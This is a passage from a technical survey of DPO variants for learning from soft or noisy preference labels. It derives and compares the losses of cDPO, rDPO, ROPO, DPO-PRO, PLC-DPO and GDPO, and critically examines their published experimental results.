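At each training step, γ-DPO runs a small side calculation to choose the values $\gamma_i$ for the current batch. This calculation lowers $\gamma_i$ most for pairs on which the policy's margin is small, while a penalty keeps the values from becoming too unequal. Pairs with a large margin therefore get a large $\gamma_i$. Since the gradient factor is $\sigma(\gamma_i - h_\theta)$, a larger $\gamma_i$ makes the update fade later as the margin grows. At a margin of 1.5, for instance, $\gamma_i = 0.5$ raises the factor from DPO's 0.182 to 0.269. The penalty is computed on the $\gamma_i$ as shares of a total, so they must be positive. The gradient factor is therefore at least as large as DPO's on every pair at the same margin, and the increase is smallest for ambiguous pairs.

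γ-DPO doesn't require collecting ten votes per pair, but the policy's margin is a poor substitute for human agreement, especially early in training. If all raters agree on a pair that the policy hasn't learned yet, the margin is small and the pair looks ambiguous. A pair that divides people evenly will look clear if the policy has already separated the two answers, and γ-DPO will then keep pushing them apart, where GDPO would leave the pair alone. Sun and colleagues are mainly concerned with noise in the labels, and the policy's margin may be good enough for that purpose. They also show that their loss approximates label smoothing, which allows for a small amount of error in each label, with a larger allowance for pairs whose margin is small.

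Sun and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs labelled by a reward model, and had GPT-4 models judge the results on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Averaged over both benchmarks, γ-DPO scored higher than DPO on all four models: 42.0 against 40.7 for Llama 3, 21.0 against 19.9 for Mistral, 67.6 against 64.6 for Gemma 2 and 45.7 against 39.5 for Qwen 2.5. Training with γ-DPO took 0.7% longer. On Llama 3 a rival method, β-DPO, scored higher still, at 42.9. β-DPO also avoids soft labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as adjusting β for a whole batch at a time, using statistics of the reward differences in that batch. Sun and colleagues did not test GDPO, and would first have needed to turn the reward model's scores into probabilities because their data had no vote shares.

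## Fitting the reported probability

GDPO uses the soft label as a weight, and for any label above 0.5 its loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Conservative DPO (cDPO) instead uses the label as a target, so its loss for the mortgage pair is lowest when the implied preference probability $\sigma(h_\theta)$ is 0.7. Some newer methods take the target from a reward model or from ratings instead of votes.

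### cDPO and the case for a target

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who developed DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe a version in which every pair has the same label, $1-\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ below one half. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, each pair has its own label and the loss is

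$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p \log \sigma(h_\theta) + (1-\hat p)\log \sigma(-h_\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the DPO loss for the pair in its original order, and the second is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. Their sum is the cross-entropy between the label and the policy's implied probability, which is the standard loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the two probabilities plus a constant that depends only on the label, so it is lowest when the probabilities match. For the mortgage pair, they match at a margin of 0.85, where the loss is still 0.611.

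Because $\log\sigma(-h) = \log\sigma(h) - h$, the same loss is also

$$-\log\sigma(h_\theta) + (1-\hat p)\,h_\theta,$$

the ordinary DPO loss plus a charge on the margin. The charge is proportional to the share of raters who preferred the other answer.

The best argument for this target comes from the derivation of DPO. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the labels are accurate, and that the policy's implied probability equals the label on every possible pair of answers. Every margin then equals the difference between the two answers' true rewards. Only the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with the true reward has that property, so a perfect cDPO fit would recover that policy. Neither DPO on majority labels nor GDPO has this guarantee.

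At $\beta = 0.1$, a target of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of 0.85, which is already a 4,800-fold change from the reference model's odds. The target doesn't mean that the model should write the short answer 70% of the time. A developer who wants to strengthen the model's preference for popular answers can lower $\beta$ without changing the labels.

The guarantee requires every pair, and a training set covers very few of them. Asadi and colleagues point out that matching the label on any single pair fixes only the ratio of two likelihoods. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01, the label is 10/11 and β is 1. A perfect fit then makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as the other. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which make both answers less likely than before training. They add a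 penalty that keeps the sum of the two log-likelihoods near its starting value, so that one can rise only if the other falls. DPO and GDPO also constrain only the ratio, so they too allow both likelihoods to fall.

### Training on every vote separately

Suppose $M$ raters vote on a pair and $k$ of them choose $y_1$. A developer could skip soft labels and give DPO all $M$ votes as separate binary examples, $k$ with $y_1$ as the winner and $M-k$ with $y_2$ as the winner. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the margin, so the average loss over these examples is

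$$\frac{1}{M}\Big[-k\log\sigma(h_\theta) - (M-k)\log\sigma(-h_\theta)\Big] = -\big[\hat p\log\sigma(h_\theta) + (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-h_\theta)\big], \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{M}.$$

That is the cDPO loss with the vote share as its label. A single vote from a random rater goes to $y_1$ with probability $p^*$, so by the same steps, the expected DPO loss is the cDPO loss with $p^*$ as the label. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) write the DPO loss in this form from the start in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

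Binary labels don't by themselves make DPO overconfident. The soft and binary versions have different expected losses only if the votes have been collapsed into a majority label. On data with one vote per comparison, like most of InstructGPT's, the expected loss of plain DPO already equals the cDPO loss. Comparisons between "soft" and "binary" training therefore partly measure the effect of discarding minority votes.

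Training on single votes differs from training on soft labels in two practical ways. First, single votes are noisier. At the start of training, a random vote on the mortgage pair produces a gradient factor of +0.5 seven times in ten and −0.5 three times in ten. The average is 0.2, the same as cDPO gives with a label of 0.7, but any one step can go in the wrong direction. Second, the two are equal only when averaged over possible votes, while a dataset contains one particular vote. A large model that sees the same pair for several epochs can memorise that vote and keep widening the margin. Averaging protects against this only to the extent that the model has to treat similar pairs alike, so collecting several votes per pair probably matters most for small datasets and large models.

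### What happens once the margin is too wide

Differentiating the cDPO loss gives a gradient factor of $\hat p - \sigma(h_\theta)$, the gap between the label and the policy's current implied probability. The table compares this factor with those for DPO (on the majority label) and GDPO. The margin that fits a label of 0.7 is 0.847.

| Margin $h$ | Label $\hat p$ | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
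| 0 | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.847 | 0.55 | 0.300 | −0.150 | 0.048 |
| 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| 0.847 | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.119 | −0.331 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.119 | −0.181 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

At a margin of zero, cDPO and GDPO give a pair the same weight, because $\hat p - \tfrac12 = (2\hat p - 1)/2$. With the same β, they would take the same first step. cDPO therefore already gives contested pairs less weight at the start of training, and geometric averaging does not reduce that weight further.

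As the margin first rises from zero, cDPO's factor falls by 0.25 per unit of margin for every label, while GDPO's factor for the mortgage pair falls by only 0.04. By a margin of 2, cDPO's factor is negative for the two contested labels, so training narrows the margin again. The factors of DPO and GDPO stay positive for every label above 0.5. The dispute is therefore over whether training should reduce a pair's margin once it exceeds what the label warrants.

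Updates from other pairs alone can make a margin that wide, because all pairs share one set of model weights. If the training data contain thousands of clear-cut comparisons in which the shorter answer won, the policy will learn to favour short answers in general, and the mortgage pair's margin will grow too.

Furuta and colleagues think that pulling back is often a mistake. They accept that cDPO may be a useful regulariser when the label is around 0.95. But when the label is near 0.5, they consider the two answers equally good and think cDPO makes unnecessary updates to balance the two likelihoods.

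The "balance" here doesn't necessarily mean even odds. On an evenly split pair, cDPO, like cIPO, pulls the policy back to the reference model's relative odds, which may favor one response. An update occurs only when training on other pairs has moved this pair's margin away from zero, and a defender of cDPO can reply that this is exactly when the label is informative. If ten raters split 5 to 5 over length, that is evidence that a general taste for short answers doesn't apply to this prompt. cDPO uses that evidence to correct the policy, whereas GDPO ignores it.

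The strength of this reply seems to depend on why the raters split. If nobody much cares which mortgage answer they get, drift on the pair is harmless and correcting it wastes model capacity. If half of them badly want the repayment schedule, the drift makes the model worse for them. A soft label of 0.5 does not distinguish the two cases. The label is also an estimate, but cDPO treats it as exact, which is a real weakness with only ten votes.

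Furuta and colleagues raise another objection with their toy problem of 100 actions. The true reward rose linearly across the actions, and the training data had two peaks, one of them at low-reward actions. A reward model trained with the cDPO loss fitted the data accurately, but the policy computed from it peaked at low-reward actions. The DPO and GDPO policies put probability on high-reward actions. Greedy decoding (always writing the most likely output) depends on where the policy peaks, so they conclude that accurate preference modelling can harm text generation.

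But the policy in this experiment is the data distribution multiplied by $e^{r}$, which is the RLHF optimum for β = 1. If cDPO recovered the true reward, its policy should peak at low-reward actions at that β. A smaller β with the same accurate reward would also move the peak. The example therefore looks more like too strong a penalty than a flaw in fitting the probabilities. cDPO's win rates in experiments with real language models are stronger evidence against it.

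### Targets from reward models and ratings

Votes are only one source of a target probability. Asadi and colleagues treat the whole family of DPO-like methods as classification, in which a developer picks a target for each pair and a loss for measuring the distance to it:

| Method | Target probability for $y_1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | cross-entropy |
| cDPO | $1-\varepsilon$, or the pair's own $\hat p$ | cross-entropy |
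| IPO | $\sigma(1/2) \approx 0.62$ for every pair | squared error in log odds |
| RPO | $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, from scores | cross-entropy |
| Reward-model distillation | $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, from a reward model | squared error in log odds |

In this scheme, RPO (reward-aware preference optimization), which Adler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is cDPO with labels computed from scores. If a judge gives the two answers scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the label is $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The label therefore depends heavily on the rating scale. Scores of 8 and 7 out of ten give $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, while the same judgement on a hundred-point scale, 80 and 70, gives $\sigma(10) = 0.99995$. Raw ratings need calibration before the label can be read as a probability.

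Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, match the rewards directly. They train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the preference data and then fit the policy's margin to the reward difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - h_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

This brings back the reward model that DPO removed, but not the reinforcement learning. A developer can compute all the rewards once, in advance. The pairs don't need preference labels, so unlabelled text can extend the dataset. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy. Fisch and colleagues prove, without assuming Bradley-Terry, that if the pairs cover all possible answers and the reward is finite, the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward.

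For a given pair, cross-entropy and squared error have the same best margin but penalise misses differently. Near the target, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.21 for the mortgage pair and about 0.0025 for a pair with a reward gap of 6. For the second pair, cross-entropy therefore barely changes between a margin of 6 and one of 7. Squared error penalises a miss of 1 equally for both pairs. It trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's exact gap even on lopsided pairs, which is useful if that gap is reliable but harmful otherwise.

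To deal with unreliable reward models, Fisch and colleagues also propose "pessimistic" versions, which aim for a policy that improves on the reference model even under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. They do this by adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. They tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model as the oracle to relabel all the pairs. To vary the bias towards length, they built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. The oracle then scored the trained policies' summaries. Distillation, and especially its pessimistic form, did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. Using one oracle for both labels and scores makes the comparison clean, but it measures only how well the policies recover that oracle's preferences.

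Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the binary label and add the ratings to it. In their method RDPO, the policy maximises a sum of the unknown reward and the rating, and the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(h_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the winner's rating minus the loser's and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. Although RDPO uses graded information, it doesn't fit a target. Its gradient factor is always positive, so it never narrows a margin. With $\beta_1 = \beta$, a rating gap of 2 raises the factor at the start of training from DPO's 0.5 to 0.88. A pair with equal ratings keeps the full 0.5, where cDPO and GDPO would make no update on an evenly split pair.

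Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds the distillation loss to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma(h_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - h_\theta)^2}{2V}\right].$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The squared term pulls the margin towards the rating gap, and the DPO term pushes it somewhat past that gap. With a gap of 0.85 and $V = 1$, the two terms balance at a margin of about 1.10. ML-RDPO can also learn from rankings on some pairs and ratings on others, whereas RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair.

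Viano and colleagues show that known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards, and that their methods avoid this growth if the ratings are accurate enough. They compared the methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using win rates against the reference model on the benchmarks AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. On average, RDPO came first and ML-RDPO second, ahead of DPO, IPO, distillation and RPO. The two methods that purely fit a score-based target, distillation and RPO, had lower average win rates than one that has no target. This is some evidence against fitting as a way to get high win rates, but weaker evidence about targets from votes, since a gap between two ratings needn't reflect how many people would choose each answer.

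### Allowing for errors in the soft label

cDPO and its relatives trust the target they are given. DPO-PRO, from Kim and colleagues, keeps the cDPO loss but assumes that the label may be somewhat wrong in the least convenient direction. It belongs to distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions close to the data. Earlier robust versions of DPO, such as DrDPO, allowed for errors in the prompts and answers as well. Kim and colleagues consider this too cautious, because developers know which prompts and answers they collected and are mainly unsure about the preferences.

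For each pair, DPO-PRO considers every probability $p$ that satisfies

$$(p - \hat p)^2 \le \rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

and puts the one with the highest loss into the cDPO formula. The developer sets $\rho$. If the policy currently favours $y_1$, the worst case is the lowest allowed value, $\hat p - \sqrt{\rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. If it favours $y_2$, the worst case is the highest. The calculation has a closed form and costs almost nothing. Its effect is to add a penalty to the cDPO loss, equal to the size of the margin times $\sqrt{\rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ (with a cap so that $p$ stays between 0 and 1).

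The standard error of a vote share from $M$ raters is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/M}$, so $\rho = 0.1$ corresponds to one standard error with ten votes. For the mortgage pair, this lowers the working label from 0.7 to 0.555 and the target margin from 0.85 to 0.22. At $\rho = 0.3$, the allowed range includes 0.5, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Like GDPO, DPO-PRO thus reduces the influence of contested pairs on the policy, but it pulls wide margins back even more strongly than cDPO does.

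Kim and colleagues tested it with the small model Phi-3-mini on the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model supplied the true preference probabilities, and the researchers corrupted them by mixing each with its reverse in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | No noise | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
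|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO leads only in the last column, where $\alpha = 0.6$. At that noise level, a true preference of 90% becomes a label of 42%, so every label points slightly towards the worse answer. All the labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and in that range the loss with $\rho = 0.1$ is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. A method that learns less from misleading labels should therefore win there almost by construction. At $\alpha = 0.3$, which is still a lot of noise, both rival methods scored higher. They also scored higher when the reward model judged the answers, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO was ahead on that measure at all noise levels.

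Doubtful labels arise more naturally in the maternal-health application. ARMMAN, a nonprofit, sends preventive-care messages to mothers by phone, and its health workers can also make a limited number of live calls each week. The researchers' simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls. A health worker states a priority in words, such as focusing on young mothers with low incomes. The language model turns this into a reward function, and a planning algorithm uses it to decide whom to call. To choose between two reward functions, a rater must judge which of the resulting call schedules better serves an ambiguous instruction. GPT-4o-mini did this ten times for each of 9,500 pairs, and the share of its votes for one function became the soft label.

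A first test with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) gave erratic results. Without added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Robustness might explain a small drop in DPO-PRO's win rate under noise, but not its 29-point gain.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, repeated the test with Phi-3-mini and added a better measure, reward functions that humans had designed for the same priorities. On these, every version of DPO-PRO beat DPO and DrDPO. Without added noise, the average reward was 5,465 for DPO, 5,678 for DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ and 5,797 with $\rho = 0.3$. Win rates were mixed. Adding noise raised the reward of every method, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels were already very noisy and that extra noise kept the models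 from fitting spurious patterns. The largest $\rho$ scored best both with and without added noise. The simplest reading is that weaker training on these labels worked better, whether the weakening came from noise or from the penalty.

In one example of overfitting, the DPO model was asked to favour both young and elderly mothers, but wrote a reward function that also favoured low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model left out income but kept education. A rival system that used Google's Gemini 2.0 and revised its own reward functions after repeated simulations reached a higher reward, 6,073, but needed more computing time for each new priority. It also needed access to an outside company's model, which is a drawback for an organisation with sensitive health data.

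DPO-PRO offers no protection when the label is exactly 1, because the allowed range shrinks to a single value and the loss becomes plain DPO. This happens even if the label comes from a single vote. For such labels, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ before applying the method, which requires guessing how often a recorded preference is wrong.

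## Treating disagreement as labelling error

Softening a label to $1-\varepsilon$ reduces the effect of a wrong preference but doesn't remove it. If every pair has a right answer and votes against it are mistakes, training should recover what an error-free rater would have chosen. Robust DPO (rDPO), ROPO and PLC-DPO all try to do this.

### The case for a right answer

Suppose the repayment schedule in the long mortgage answer contains an arithmetic error that seven raters noticed and three didn't check for. The model shouldn't learn from this vote that the short answer is better with probability 0.7, because the vote measures how hard the error is to spot. The pair is as instructive as a unanimous one, yet GDPO would cut its initial update to 40% of what a unanimous pair gets. This matters most for answers that take expertise to judge, such as code with a subtle bug, because competent raters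 may barely outvote the others.

Labelling mistakes are probably common. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that estimate the noise in preference labels at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so the figure doesn't measure how often raters are wrong. Agreement rates can't separate mistakes from differences in taste either. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is equally consistent with an 84-to-16 split in taste on every pair and with every pair having a right answer that each rater misses 16% of the time.

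### Deriving rDPO from a flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every recorded preference has the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being the reverse of the true one. The DPO loss is $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$ on the recorded order and $\ell(-h)$ with the answers swapped. The goal is a loss that can be computed from the recorded label and whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true label.

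Try a weighted sum, $a\,\ell(h) + b\,\ell(-h)$. If $h$ is the margin in the true order, the average over flips is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(h) + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon) b\big]\,\ell(-h).$$

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so the loss is

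$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

By construction, its expected value is exactly the clean DPO loss. Since $\ell(-h) = \ell(h) + h$, it also simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,h.$$

cDPO, which amounts to label smoothing, adds $\varepsilon h$ to the DPO loss, whereas rDPO subtracts a multiple of $h$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the gradient factor at the start of training is 1.25 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.2 for cDPO. rDPO therefore pushes harder on every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Because most labels are right, the extra push on correct labels outweighs the extra push on flipped ones by just enough to cancel the noise on average.

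The cancellation works only over many pairs. On any one recorded pair, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and its gradient factor never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Flipped pairs could therefore push a large model that memorises individual pairs far in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified class of policies, assuming the training answers cover the relevant possibilities well. Under that bound, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 25 times at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

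Their first experiment satisfies the assumptions almost perfectly. GPT-2 large, a small language model, learned to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on the unflipped labels also scored 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model used for reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

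cDPO's low score has a simple explanation. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO already aims on average for a probability of 0.6. Smoothing each recorded label to 0.6 lowers that target to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, which leaves almost nothing to learn.

The true rate of labelling error in Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of $\varepsilon$, found that 0.1 worked best for rDPO, and used the same value for cDPO. Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with rDPO raised its win rate by 51.2% over that of the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. This test is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ was tuned only for rDPO.

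### A flip rate is not a vote share

rDPO divides by $1-2\varepsilon$ and GDPO multiplies by $2\hat p - 1$. For the mortgage pair, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, both numbers are 0.4. Averaged over the ten votes, rDPO's initial gradient factor is $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 1.25 = 0.5$, the same as DPO gives a unanimous pair. GDPO's is 0.2.

The two methods disagree because they answer different questions. A vote share describes how people split on one pair. A flip rate describes how often the recording process reverses a preference, whatever the pair. Both can be present at once. If a share $p^*$ of the population truly prefers $y_1$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of votes flip at random, the expected share $q$ of recorded votes for $y_1$ satisfies

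$$2q - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2p^* - 1).$$

The agreement that a developer observes is thus a product of reliability and true agreement. rDPO divides out the first factor, while GDPO scales the margin by the whole product. A 7-to-3 vote does not reveal the two factors separately. Taking $q = 0.7$:

| Assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Implied true share $p^*$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
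| 0.3 | 1.00 |

Formally, rDPO can accommodate real disagreement. If it were trained on the individual votes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its target share for this pair would be 0.75. It treats all disagreement as error only if the developer sets $\varepsilon$ high enough to account for every contrary vote. Above 0.3, the implied share for this pair exceeds 1, and the average loss no longer has a minimum. A single flip rate for a whole dataset can therefore be right on average but far too high for pairs on which people really differ.

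In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues suggest a different adjustment for known noise, replacing $\hat p$ with $(1-\varepsilon)\hat p + \varepsilon(1-\hat p)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this moves the mortgage label from 0.7 to 0.66, away from the 0.75 that rDPO implies. The formula correctly predicts the noisy label when $\hat p$ comes from clean votes, but it counts the noise twice when $\hat p$ comes from votes that already contain the errors.

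### ROPO's bounded term and GROPO

rDPO requires an estimate of $\varepsilon$. ROPO avoids this by adding a second term to the DPO loss, $\sigma(-h)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The two orders of a pair have values that sum to 1, so the average of this term over random flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(h) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-h).$$

Label flips shift and shrink the curve but do not move its minimum for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. This is because the gradient of the bounded term approaches zero when the policy strongly contradicts a label. In DPO, the gradient factor approaches 1 in that case, so a mislabelled pair can get the largest update in the batch.

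Liang and colleagues prove that the bounded term by itself drives the implied preference to 1 whenever more than half of raters favour an answer, so it doesn't preserve vote shares. Their main experiments give this term 14 times the weight of the DPO term, which turns a 70% majority into a target of about 0.95 and a 55% majority into one of about 0.79.

The full ROPO procedure also alternates training with filtering. It discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, then partly replaces them with new pairs in which one of the original answers is preferred to one that the model has just written. Liang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' outputs with reference answers. The win rates for Mistral-7B on two of the datasets, in percent, were:

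| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

With both models and on all three datasets, rDPO scored below DPO when no noise was added and above it when 40% of labels were flipped. This is roughly as expected for a correction that amplifies every label, and it suggests that rDPO is worth using only when labelling errors are frequent.

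ROPO's lead of 16 points on unflipped TL;DR data is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original labels are very noisy. It could also come from the replacement pairs, or from pushing contested pairs towards the majority's choice, which a single judge may reward. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3% and filtering added another 1.7 points, which doesn't support their claim that filtering is the most effective component. Filtering is also fairly imprecise. In one test on TL;DR, it marked the highest-loss fifth of the data for removal, but 40% of those pairs had labels that had not been artificially flipped.

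Geometric ROPO (GROPO) replaces $h$ with $(2\hat p-1)h$ in both terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GROPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p - 1)h_\theta\big) - \gamma\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)h_\theta\big)\Big].$$

Furuta and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Reversing a soft label negates $2\hat p - 1$, so the two versions of the bounded term still sum to 1 and the argument about random flips still applies. Unlike ROPO, GROPO has an agreement factor, which makes the initial update smaller for contested pairs. The gradient factor printed in the paper has a minus sign where differentiation gives a plus. With the paper's settings, the printed version would train the policy towards the less popular answer. Against answers from PaLM 2-L, GROPO's win rates were about 2 to 3 points above ROPO's on all four main datasets, though GROPO also used a larger β on three of them.

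### Sorting labels into clean, flipped and tied

In *PLC-DPO* (August 2026), Cho, Ahn and Yun try to identify which labels are wrong and reverse them. Their method gives each pair three weights that sum to 1, one each for the label being clean, flipped or a tie. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, and the flip weight multiplies the DPO loss with the answers swapped. The tie weight multiplies $\log(1+e^{|h|})$, which is lowest when the margin $h$ is zero.

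PLC-DPO computes the weights from the policy's own margin. It subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation to get a score $z$. A high $z$ raises the clean weight, a low $z$ raises the flip weight, and a $z$ near zero raises the tie weight. Training starts with plain DPO and later applies the corrections mainly to pairs where one weight dominates.

"Flipped" therefore means a margin well below average, which can still be positive. If margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.25 gets $z = -1.5$ and counts as probably flipped, even though the policy's ranking matches the label. Contested pairs whose margins grow slowly seem especially likely to be counted this way.

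PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as judge. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. Cho and colleagues call it "rDPO" but attribute it to a paper on answer length, so it may not be Chowdhury's method. PLC-DPO's average win rate was 74.3% on HH-Golden and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but about 50% on the two datasets that Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean. When they flipped 30% of the labels in those two datasets, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose to about 70%, and ROPO's was within 3 points of that.

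PLC-DPO finds many artificial errors. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. PLC-DPO has more trouble identifying ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, its win rate against DPO rose from 8.3 to 18.5 points above 50%. But a model trained on the ordinary data gave such pairs an average tie weight of only 0.094, compared with 0.084 for normal pairs. The difference in average flip weight was larger, with 0.194 for the tied pairs and 0.127 for normal pairs.

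The test on human disagreement used MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair:

| Human judgements | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Majority called it a tie | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The groups are in the right order, and the differences between them are statistically significant but small. (The paper lists the divided group as 1.6% below the unanimous one, but by its averages the divided group is about 11% above.) Even when people disagree, over 90% of the weight goes to the two possibilities in which one answer is better. PLC-DPO may be useful for detecting reversed labels, but these results are weak evidence that it detects disagreement.

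### Geometric averaging under random flips

GDPO wasn't designed to correct errors, but one might hope that smaller updates on contested pairs would also limit the harm from wrong labels. Furuta and colleagues tested this on Plasma Plan by flipping labels with probability $\varepsilon$. For GDPO, a flip turns a soft label $\hat p$ into $1-\hat p$. The win rates against PaLM 2-L, in percent, were:

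| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | DPO | GDPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.16 | 85.48 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 83.04 | 84.32 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 81.53 | 82.81 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 79.56 | 81.07 | 1.51 |

GDPO scored higher than DPO at every noise level, but it also scored higher without noise. With 30% of the labels flipped, GDPO lost 4.4 points and DPO lost 3.6. The difference between those losses comes to 7 of the 861 test prompts, with one training run per setting. This is too little evidence to conclude that GDPO is more fragile, but the results suggest that it is no more robust.

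Flipping labels at random with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected first update by $1-2\varepsilon$ in both methods, because a confident label is as likely to flip as a doubtful one and GDPO gives a flipped confident label nearly full weight. Geometric averaging should do better if mistakes cluster on pairs with labels near 0.5, as real mistakes plausibly do, but experiments with random flips can't test this.

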